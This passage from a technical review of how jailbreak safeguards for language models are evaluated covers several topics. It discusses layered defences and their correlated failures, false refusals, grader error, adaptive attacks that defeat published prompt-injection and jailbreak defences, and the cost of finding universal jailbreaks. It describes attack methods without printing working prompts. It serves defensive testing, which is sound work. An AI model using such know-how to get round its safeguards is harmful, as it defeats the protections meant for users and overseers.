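Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same 800 attack prompts to each safeguard on Vicuna. The improbable-text filter and one of the probes blocked none of them, so their failures had a correlation of 1. On Llama-2, the other probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but barely changed which attacks succeeded, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. A test therefore has to run the same prompts on the unprotected model to measure how many successful attacks a safeguard prevents.

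### Different attacks, different safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed used a second adaptive attack, in which another language model reads the replies and rewrites its own prompts. This attack tried a median of only 24 prompts per goal. The table compares both adaptive attacks on Vicuna with a static attack that adds one fixed string to every request. The last column shows refusals of 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones.

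| Safeguard | Success, automated search | Success, rewriting model | Success, fixed string | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 32% | 8% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% | 0% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 13% | 39% |
| Voting over altered copies | 65% | 19% | 5% | 20% |
| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 24% | 0% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 29% | 26% |
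| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 32% | 15% |
| Unusual-token test | 74% | 24% | 32% | 8% |
| All except the guard | 57% | – | – | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | – | – | 83% |

The guard classifier cut the search's success rate from 74% to 3%, but it did little against the second attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that 81% of the second attack's attempts failed against the guard, but 78% failed with no safeguard. This comparison slightly understates the guard's effect, because attacks on a protected model started from prompts that the attack on the unprotected model had already found.

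The refusal-priming prompt did nothing against the search but stopped about two thirds of the second attack's successes. This is the study's best argument for combining safeguards, and the correlations don't show it because each one comes from a single attack. In principle, the guard and the priming prompt would together cover both attacks. However, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked only four pairs as assembled systems, and this pair was not among them.

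### What the assembled system let through

Without the guard, the other six safeguards together let through 57% of attacks. The best of them alone let through 65%, so the other five had some effect. The rate predicted from separate tests was lower, at 47%. This prediction counted a goal as reachable only if the attacker had reached it through every safeguard separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the higher measured rate to interactions between safeguards, which separate tests cannot detect.

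Much of the difference probably has a simpler cause. A random search sometimes misses a goal by bad luck, and a prediction that requires six successful searches counts every such miss as protection. The formula for two layers shows how large this effect is. Two searches against the unprotected model, each with a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, would both reach only

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%

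of the goals. For three of the four pairs, the separate tests predicted 65% to 67%, almost exactly what two searches against no safeguard would give. The assembled pairs actually let through 72% to 76%. The prediction method is therefore unreliable even if the safeguards don't interact at all, and a developer has to attack the assembled system to learn its success rate.

### How false refusals accumulate

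An attack has to get past every layer, but a legitimate request fails if a single layer refuses it. If the layers' mistakes are independent and layer i refuses a share fᵢ of legitimate requests, the system refuses

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

Five layers that each refuse 2% of legitimate requests would together refuse 9.6% if their refusals were independent. The total is lower if the layers tend to refuse the same requests. A layer that differs from the others is more likely to stop additional attacks, but also more likely to refuse additional legitimate requests.

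In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna, 60% of the harmless requests were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested separately. If the safeguards had made mistakes independently, the figure would have been 81%, so their refusals overlapped. But the assembled system refused 83%, including 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone. Luck in a search cannot explain this, because the harmless requests were fixed and the gap was the same in all three runs. The likely cause is that the priming prompt and the voting method change what the model generates, so each alters the conditions under which the other safeguards work. The assembled system also refused all but two of 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench.

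Adding six safeguards to the guard reduced the search's success rate by about one percentage point and caused the system to refuse an additional 57% of the harmless requests. This is a very poor trade-off, even though ordinary users would see fewer refusals because both sets contain requests that look harmful.

### When a second layer adds something

Other studies suggest that layers help more when they use different information, as the probe and external classifier combined by Cunningham and colleagues do.

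Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found the same pattern among checks on AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database. Of 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, a set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4%, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3% of the actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if their failures were independent, but they both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

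These results cover only fixed examples. Yang points out that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rules also missed 53% of the harmful actions in one unfamiliar set, mostly about cloud systems, so their independence helped much less there.

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (November 2026), Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji tested a layered defence against an attacking language model that had ten attempts at each of 300 harmful goals. The defence puts markers around the user's request and tells the model to treat the marked text as data, a method called spotlighting. It then adds a self-reminder. After the model answers, the same model rereads only its answer, in a new context, and the system replaces the answer with a refusal if the model judges it harmful.

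| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompts | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts | False refusal, Qwen / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 9.6% / 8.0% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 10.8% / 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 12.4% / 13.6% |
| All three layers | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 19.6% / 25.6% |

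The layered defence had the lowest attack success on both models, though on Llama its advantage over the self-reminder alone was not statistically significant after ten attempts. With fixed prompts on Qwen, adding the reminder to spotlighting reduced attack success only from 20.3% to 18.3%, and then adding the output check reduced it to 9.7%. The check caused 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. An output check with a single input defence might therefore protect nearly as well as the full layered defence and refuse less, but this combination still needs testing.

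Bayoumi and colleagues argue that the self-reminder adds little because the two input defences fail on the same requests. On Qwen, 73% of the goals that the attacker reached despite spotlighting were also reachable despite the self-reminder. That is weak evidence, because the attacker got past the self-reminder on 60% of all goals, and the correlation is only about 0.3. When the researchers repeated an attack on the same system, about a quarter of the outcomes changed, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 between runs. By Alotaibi and Ahmed's standard, the overlap is no larger than we would expect from chance and the difficulty of the goals.

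An earlier version of the defence shows how a design can make layers fail together. A classifier checked each request first, and the system applied the other defences only if the classifier flagged it, so any harmful request the classifier missed bypassed them all. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

Luo and Han (2026) are more optimistic about layering defences in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They tested 19 attacks and 15 defences and found that well-chosen combinations made models much safer with little loss of usefulness. However, they measured usefulness by the quality of answers to ordinary instructions, which may reveal little about whether the models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

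### Measuring the whole system

A developer should attack the complete system, with its layers in the order used in deployment, using at least two different kinds of attack. Repeating each attack with new random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance, and sending the same prompts to the unprotected model shows which attacks the safeguards stopped. The developer should also send legitimate requests through the complete system, since testing each safeguard separately can miss refusals that occur only when the safeguards run together.

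Removing one layer at a time and repeating these tests shows what each layer contributes. A layer's own error rate is a poor measure of its contribution. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rule set's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human reviewer as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three language-model judges had missed.

A perfect result on attacks can be misleading. On Llama-2, Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards stopped all 300 attempts by the automated search, but the system also refused all 500 harmless requests. If the attempts had been independent, zero successes in 300 would still be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 1%.

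## Scoring answers for harm, usefulness and false refusal

To measure an attack success rate, a tester collects harmful requests, runs them through the protected system, has a grader label the answers and calculates the rate from the labels. A mistake at any of these steps can make a safeguard look stronger or weaker than it is.

### Choosing the requests

Many later tests build on three projects from 2024. HarmBench provides 400 harmful requests in seven categories and a model trained to grade the answers. JailbreakBench provides 100 requests and 300 human-labeled answers that developers can use to check their graders. StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing an answer is.

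A request belongs in a test set of harmful requests only if a good answer to it would do harm. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 requests that another team had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, the tested models answered 31% to 52% of them, and 80% to 94% in some categories. Many of the requests were harmless, such as questions about dating apps or about how adult websites charge subscribers. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A safeguard can improve its score on a set like this by refusing questions that it should let through.

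Ambiguous requests also make the score depend on how the grader interprets them. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade six models' answers to the HarmBench requests under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Averaged over the six models, the share of harmful answers ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%. Most of this variation came from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the set. Their rate varied by 39.6 percentage points, enough to move the overall rate by about 10 points. The rate for chemical and biological requests varied by only 4.3 points, but that is still large relative to the category's 5.5% average. Reporting each category separately at least shows which rates are most uncertain.

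Dual-use requests, which can serve attackers and defenders alike, are harder to score. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) leaves out cyberattacks partly for this reason. The benchmark has 500 adversarial requests about weapons, political violence and crime, which experts wrote while probing models from several companies. Each is paired with a harmless request on a similar topic, such as a question about aspirin for a request about a chemical weapon. These pairs can show whether a model refuses a whole subject, but they are less useful for testing how it treats a toxicologist whose legitimate questions closely resemble an attacker's.

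### Answers that comply without helping

An answer that isn't a refusal may still be empty, wrong or much worse than the model's usual work. To measure this directly, a tester would need the expertise to judge, say, a weapon design, and would also need to know how well the same model answers without restrictions.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by forbidding harmless questions. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse biology or mathematics, applied eight kinds of jailbreak and checked the answers against known solutions. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

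tax = (accuracy without restrictions − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy without restrictions

Accuracy after a jailbreak is measured only on the questions that the model answered. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. The most damaging jailbreak had a tax of 91%, meaning that accuracy fell by 91% of its original value, to about 8%. Simply overriding the instruction to refuse did not reduce accuracy, which shows that the restriction itself had not weakened the model.

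They also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training by rewording mathematics problems to involve crime. To check whether the odd wording itself caused errors, they made a second version about unicorns and magic potions. Some jailbreaks got an answer to more than 99% of the crime problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

A jailbreak's success rate and its tax were largely unrelated, so a tester needs to measure both. Suppose one jailbreak succeeds 90% of the time with a tax of 80%, and another succeeds 40% of the time with a tax of 5%. The first gives an attacker 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the correct answers that an unrestricted model would give, and the second gives 0.4 × 0.95 = 38%.

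Newer models lose much less capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models using five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning. Opus 4.6 lost 2% under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that defeated Anthropic's classifiers.

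Nikolić and colleagues had found that larger Llama models lost about as much as smaller ones. The choice of jailbreaks may explain the difference. Most jailbreaks in the newer study give the model a demanding extra task, which a stronger model handles better. The most damaging jailbreaks in the older study had another model rewrite the request, and a stronger model cannot recover information lost in the rewriting. Zhu and colleagues also asked each question in ten ways and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

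They conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. That seems right, although the tax may remain substantial for long tasks. Losses were larger on questions that required more reasoning, and a preliminary test of an agent task found an average loss of 40%. Multiple-choice questions also understate the loss, because a model that normally gets 79% right would still score about 25% by guessing among four options, a tax of only 68%.

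### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric breaks the judgement of harm into specific questions. In FORTRESS, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each request, for instance whether the answer lists the necessary equipment. Three models from different companies answer each question, and the majority decides. If three of five questions get a yes, the answer scores 60. The risk score is the average over all 500 requests. These are the results for five models from 2024 and 2025:

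| Model | Risk score (0–100) | Harmless partners refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8% |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.7 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.6% |

About 8% of the panel's yes verdicts disagreed with the human labels, and the panel missed about 6% of the cases that people labeled yes. OpenAI's o3 did almost as well alone, so the other two graders added little on average.

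An average also hides how harm is distributed. A risk score of 20 could mean that a fifth of the answers were fully harmful or that every answer was slightly harmful. Because all questions count equally, an answer that gives an attacker only the one missing step gets a low score.

Studies that grade answers on a five-point scale can use different thresholds for a successful attack. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, count an attack as successful only if the answer scores 5. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counts any score of 3 or higher, so the two studies classify answers that score 3 or 4 differently.

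### How often graders are wrong

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-source graders on 100 of JailbreakBench's labelled answers, half of them harmful. A model then rewrote the answers in the style of a story. People gave the rewritten answers the same labels as before, but some graders changed their labels.

| Grader | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed | Harmful answers missed, story style |
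|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 22% | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% |

Each rate comes from 50 answers, so a difference of two percentage points is one answer. The larger changes are still worrying, because jailbreaks often change a model's style. When Eiras and colleagues altered the answers to mislead the graders but left the harmful content in place, WildGuard missed every harmful answer. Graders of translations, code and mathematics can also be manipulated, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. None of the eight defences they tried was best on all three of robustness, ordinary accuracy and cost.

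A grader's error rate also depends on the model being tested. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that the HarmBench grader's false positive rate ranges from 1% for GPT-4o to 43% for a model with circuit breaking, a defence that interrupts harmful output. Comparing models with this grader would make the defended model look much less safe than it is.

The more attempts an attack makes, the more likely it is that a grader's false positives will make it look successful. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, it will flag about ten in 10,000 attempts that all produce harmless answers, and the attack will appear to have succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers five attacks, one of which made up to 10,000 attempts per request, on four open-weight models. People labelled 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT grader had flagged as harmful and agreed with the grader on only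 1,437 (22%), even though an answer could count as harmful if its instructions would not work.

The paper also reports that four other graders did little better than chance on these answers. That result overstates how unreliable graders usually are, because the sample contained only answers that one grader had already flagged. It left out plain refusals, which are easy to grade and make up most of a typical test.

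Giving the grader better instructions may not be enough. In Zhang's study, DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the grader's instructions, and much of that variation came from wording alone. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but several in the middle changed order. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which instructions were most accurate. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 graders and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their default assumptions. A hospital that gives a grader its own policy may therefore still get verdicts based on general rules.

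Graders sometimes refuse to grade an answer, as happened with 240 of 8,003 answers in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of layered safeguards. A second grader judged 167 of those 240 to be successful attacks. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each safeguard.

### Correcting a success rate for grader error

If a tester knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra can correct the result. Let a be the share of harmless answers that the grader wrongly flags, and b the share of harmful answers that it misses. The grader then flags a share 1 − b of the harmful answers and a share a of the others:

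observed rate = (1 − b) × true rate + a × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose a is 2.3% and b is 23.6%.

| Observed success rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | −0.4% |
| 5% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 10.4% |
| 30% | 37.4% |

This grader's false alarms alone would produce an observed rate of 2.3%, so a tester cannot tell an observed 2% from a true rate of zero. False alarms and misses cancel out at a true rate of about 9%. The grader overstates the danger when the true rate is lower than that and understates it when the rate is higher.

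The correction is only as accurate as the error rates, which are estimated from a limited number of human labels. If people found 7 false alarms among 300 harmless answers, the estimate of a would be 2.3%, but the real value could plausibly be between 0.9% and 4.7%. An observed rate of 5% would then correspond to a true rate between about 0.4% and 5.4%, even if b were known exactly. The lower the success rate a developer wants to demonstrate, the more harmless answers people have to label.

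Testers must also use the grader's error rates for the system under test. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%. The grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly, but it reports a success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if it flags 90% of the harmful answers and 30% of the harmless ones from the first system, but 76% and 16% from the second. Testers therefore need labels for each system and each type of attack.

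These labels have to include answers that the grader passed as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the observed rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. This removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers the grader missed.

### When two success rates are comparable

Even with a perfect grader, two success rates may measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that rates are comparable only if they share the same definition of success, range of attacker goals and conditions, including the number of attempts. In one published comparison they discuss, a new attack succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. The new attack had produced 392 answers per request and submitted the most promising one for grading, while the older attack had produced only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt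 would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

One study tested the effect of repetition alone by sending 160 plain requests to Llama-2-7B-chat 50 times each, with very random sampling and no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. In an earlier study with a similar number of attempts, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model, and most stayed below 60%. A new jailbreak should therefore have to beat plain repetition.

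Some of that 83% may be grader error, however. A grader with a false positive rate of 2.3% would flag at least one of 50 harmless answers 69% of the time if its mistakes were independent. The correction for a single attempt doesn't account for this, so testers should have people check the flagged answers whenever they count the best of many attempts.

Measuring the same model with and without an attack avoids some of these problems. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry group MLCommons, describes a benchmark that does this. It uses the same grader to score a model's safety on ordinary harmful requests and again after applying a fixed set of jailbreaks. The difference between the two scores is the Resilience Gap. In the first draft version, the average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.8 percentage points under attack.

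If the grader has the same error rates in both parts, its false alarms cancel out, but the measured gap is still only 1 − a − b times the true gap. With the error rates above, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 14.8. Jailbreaks can change an answer's style, though, so the error rates may differ between the parts. A small gap also doesn't mean a model is safe. A model whose score falls from 50% to 45% has a smaller gap than one whose score falls from 99% to 85%.

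### What a safeguard costs legitimate users

People wrote the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest, while an automated method generated the roughly 80,000 in OR-Bench. Both sets are deliberately difficult, so their results don't predict how many ordinary users will be refused. Suppose a safeguard refuses 22% of harmless requests that sound dangerous and 0.1% of other harmless requests. If 1% of harmless requests sound dangerous, the overall false refusal rate is only about 0.3%. The 22% still matters to the nurses and security engineers who send most of those requests.

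Refusal rates from real traffic, such as those Anthropic reported for its classifiers, show how often a system refuses typical users. But real requests aren't labelled as harmful or harmless, so these rates include correct refusals. Testers need results on labelled prompts as well as real traffic, along with tests on ordinary work such as mathematics and programming, which some guardrails also block.

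The rate also depends on the protected model. Wang and colleagues found that Gradient Cuff, a guardrail that uses the model's own gradients, refused 8.3% of ordinary instructions when it protected Llama-3-8B. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports 13.9% on the same benchmark with Vicuna-13B. Two other guardrails blocked nearly every harmless request when they protected Qwen3.5-9B. Those figures come from a paper that proposes a competing guardrail, so independent tests would be useful.

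Some safeguards make a model's answers worse without making it refuse, as constant steering did on school mathematics problems. Running the same task benchmark with and without the safeguard shows this loss of quality.

Wang and colleagues also measured delay and memory use for their guardrails. Most added no more than half a second to legitimate requests. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, had the lowest attack success rate when it checked requests, but it was among the slowest and used the most memory. Delay should be measured on legitimate requests, because a guardrail can save time by blocking an attack early, which lowers the average delay.

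As with layered safeguards, attack results need to be compared with those for the unprotected model. Across nine types of attack, 23.7% succeeded against Llama-3-8B alone. A small classifier called Prompt Guard let 59.7% of the attacks through, but only 16.3% succeeded because the model refused many of these. Prompt Guard would give much less protection to a model with weaker safety training.

Wang and colleagues combine attack success, delay, memory use, false refusals and the share of attacks that pass the guardrail into one score with equal weights. Prompt Guard ranks first, and GuardReasoner's request check ranks last. A company that protects against weapons development would be unlikely to choose a guardrail on that basis. The scores also depend on which guardrails are in the test, because each measure is scaled between the best and worst results. One very slow guardrail would therefore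 make all the others look fast.

### Comparing methods at the same false refusal rate

Settings such as a classifier's threshold trade missed attacks against false refusals, so a comparison can rank two methods in the wrong order if their developers chose different settings. The table shows invented results for two classifiers.

| False refusal rate | Attacks missed by A | Attacks missed by B |
|---|---|---|
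| 1% | 43% | 63% |
| 10% | 11% | 24% |

Method A misses fewer attacks than method B at both a 1% and a 10% false refusal rate. But if A's developer reports results at 1% and B's developer reports them at 10%, B appears better, missing 24% of attacks against A's 43%. To avoid this, testers can adjust each method until it refuses the same share of the same legitimate requests, then compare attack success. Reporting results over a range of false refusal rates is better still, because one method may be best at 0.1% and another at 5%.

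In the FORTRESS results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower risk score than o1 but refused four times as many harmless requests. These figures alone don't show whether Claude's safeguards were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or were just stricter.

A method without an adjustable setting, such as a fixed safety prompt, can be compared with a mixture of two settings of another method. If a system applied A's strict setting to a random half of requests and its loose setting to the rest, it would refuse 5.5% of legitimate requests and miss 27% of attacks. A safety prompt that also refuses 5.5% of legitimate requests should miss fewer than 27% of attacks to be worth using instead. The mixture is useful only for comparison, because an attacker could resend a request until the loose setting applied.

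## Testing against attackers who adapt

An attack success rate also depends on who is attacking. *Security Stress Test*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an extreme case. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every undisguised harmful request, but attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. One public jailbreak, written for the model's predecessor, worked unchanged.

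### Describing the attacker

A threat model states which attackers a safeguard is meant to stop. For a language model, it should specify at least the following:

- Knowledge: whether attackers know which safeguards are in place and how they work.
- Access: what they can see and change, including any feedback from the safeguards.
- Skill: whether they can invent jailbreaks or only copy them.
- Attempts: how often they can try before the provider notices and bans them.
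- Budget: how much time, money and computation they can spend.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, attackers have the weights, can observe activations and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. At the next level, they can only send inputs, but they receive token probabilities along with the answer. These probabilities help because they can show that a failed attempt came close. At the lowest level, they see only the answer.

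The right threat model depends on the harm. For a pharmacy's chatbot, a developer might worry mostly about customers who try a few tricks from the internet and then give up. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer has to consider a funded team that has read the published papers on the safeguards and can work for months. Testing against the first kind of attacker provides little evidence about whether the safeguards would stop the second.

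### Why testers assume that the attacker knows the defence

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Designs leak, and an opponent can often infer them, so relying on their secrecy is risky.

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers adopted the same principle after many defences failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by making gradients useless to the attacker. This stopped the standard attack programs, but the classifiers still made mistakes on slightly altered images. Attacks designed for these seven defences broke six completely and one partially. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends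 stating a threat model and then attacking the defence with methods designed for that defence.

Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of language models have largely ignored this advice. Many studies reuse a fixed set of old jailbreaks, or run a general attack program with little computation and without adjusting it to the defence. Language models are also harder to test than image classifiers. Simple programs find better attacks on image classifiers than people do, but skilled people still outperform programs at attacking language models, so a thorough test of a language model needs both people and programs.

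### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Nasr and colleagues later published the work at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. All their attacks repeat one cycle, in which the attacker proposes inputs, scores the results, keeps the most promising ones and uses them to propose better ones. The four kinds of attack differ in how they do this:

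- Gradient methods calculate which changes to the input should help, which requires white-box access.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they work.
- Search methods have a language model produce variations on the best attacks found so far.
- Human red-teaming relies on people, in this case more than 500 participants in an online competition.

For each defence, the researchers chose the automated method they expected to work best. Some of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email.

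| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off part of the input | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
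| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify the input or output | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies the input | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from a known task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's task and compares its actions | 95% |

Most of the original studies reported attack success rates near zero. On the static attacks in one benchmark, for example, MetaSecAlign let through 2%, and the two prompting defences let through as little as 1%.

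Nasr and colleagues tested each defence largely as its developers had, so the tasks and definitions of success differ. They warn that the numbers are not necessarily comparable, so the table is not a ranking of the defences. The results do show that the earlier tests had missed serious weaknesses.

The results are also less direct evidence about jailbreaks than the paper's title suggests. Ten of the 12 defences were tested against prompt injection. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against jailbreaks, and Circuit Breakers changes the model's weights, so RPO is the only inference-time method in the study that failed against jailbreaks. The attacks on the classifiers also used each classifier's confidence score, which a deployed system can keep private. Hiding the score might slow an attacker but wouldn't necessarily stop one, since people with limited feedback still produced 123 successful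 injections against the classifiers in the strictest setting.

Keeping MELON's design secret would have helped a little, but a test that relied on secrecy would still have shown that the defence was badly broken. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew the full design.

On a selected subset of cases, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every case. Hundreds of people took part and only one had to succeed in each case, so the result doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program. But real systems also face many attackers, so the collective result is more relevant to developers.

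Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers. They gave their attacks plenty of computation to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. Testers have to measure how much effort an attack takes if they want to know how many real attackers could do the same.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures it as the time its red team takes to find a universal jailbreak. In a December 2025 talk, Davies, a member of that team, compared two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to break and the second more than seven hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, calls this a roughly 40-fold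 improvement, but every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable.

The improvement was not universal. Some of the latest models at the time took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies attributes the difference mainly to companies' investment in safeguards. In a public competition, more capable models were only slightly more robust, and scores on a capability benchmark explained about 10% of the variation in robustness.

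Davies calls hours a "pretty rough metric", and the 40-fold figure is a rough comparison of two models. The team broke the first in 10 minutes with a public attack it already knew, while the seven hours for the second included finding a new attack. But the team's methods improve over time, so the second model may have faced a stronger attacker. The figure also applies only to whoever finds the jailbreak. Once someone publishes it, others can copy it in minutes until the provider blocks it.

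### What a jailbreak costs in dollars

FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

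The combinations were tested on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half the requests ask for technical details without stating a harmful purpose, and the other half are openly harmful. A combination counts as a universal jailbreak for a domain if it works on at least 54 of the domain's 72 requests (75%).

Running every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so they screened the combinations in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

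1. Try the combination on 8 requests, and continue if it works on at least 4.
2. Try it on 24 different requests, and continue if it works on at least 12.
3. Try it on all 72 requests and apply the 75% threshold.

The first stage uses little compute, removes most weak combinations and rarely removes a strong one. If the outcomes are independent, a combination that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing, while one that works 20% of the time has a 6% chance.

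These were the results in July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's combinations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. An experienced attacker would therefore probably spend less than the amounts in the table.

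The $58 figure is the total cost of the random tests divided by the number of jailbreaks found that were universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes it as the price of an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain. This is wrong because Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

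### What it means to find none

The lower bound of $14,000 comes from a calculation known as the rule of three. Suppose a share w of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. The probability of finding none among n random combinations is

(1 − w)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nw)

If a fraction w of combinations succeed, the chance that n combinations chosen at random include no successes is 5% when nw is about 3. A tester who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that w is no higher than about 3/n. For 1,000 combinations, this limit is 0.3%, so an attacker choosing at random would have to try at least 333 combinations on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing one combination gives a lower bound on the attacker's average cost.

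Timm and colleagues overstate their result when they say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. The bound is on the average spend, and some lucky attackers will spend less. If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100 tries.

The exact dollar figure is also doubtful, so it's safer to treat the bound as a rough estimate. The researchers consider one attacker who screens each combination on 8 requests and another who tests each one on 103. Almost no combination passes the screen on a well-defended model, so their formula should give the second attacker a bound about 13 times as high. But they list $14,200 for both attackers and for every model, even though the models' prices differ.

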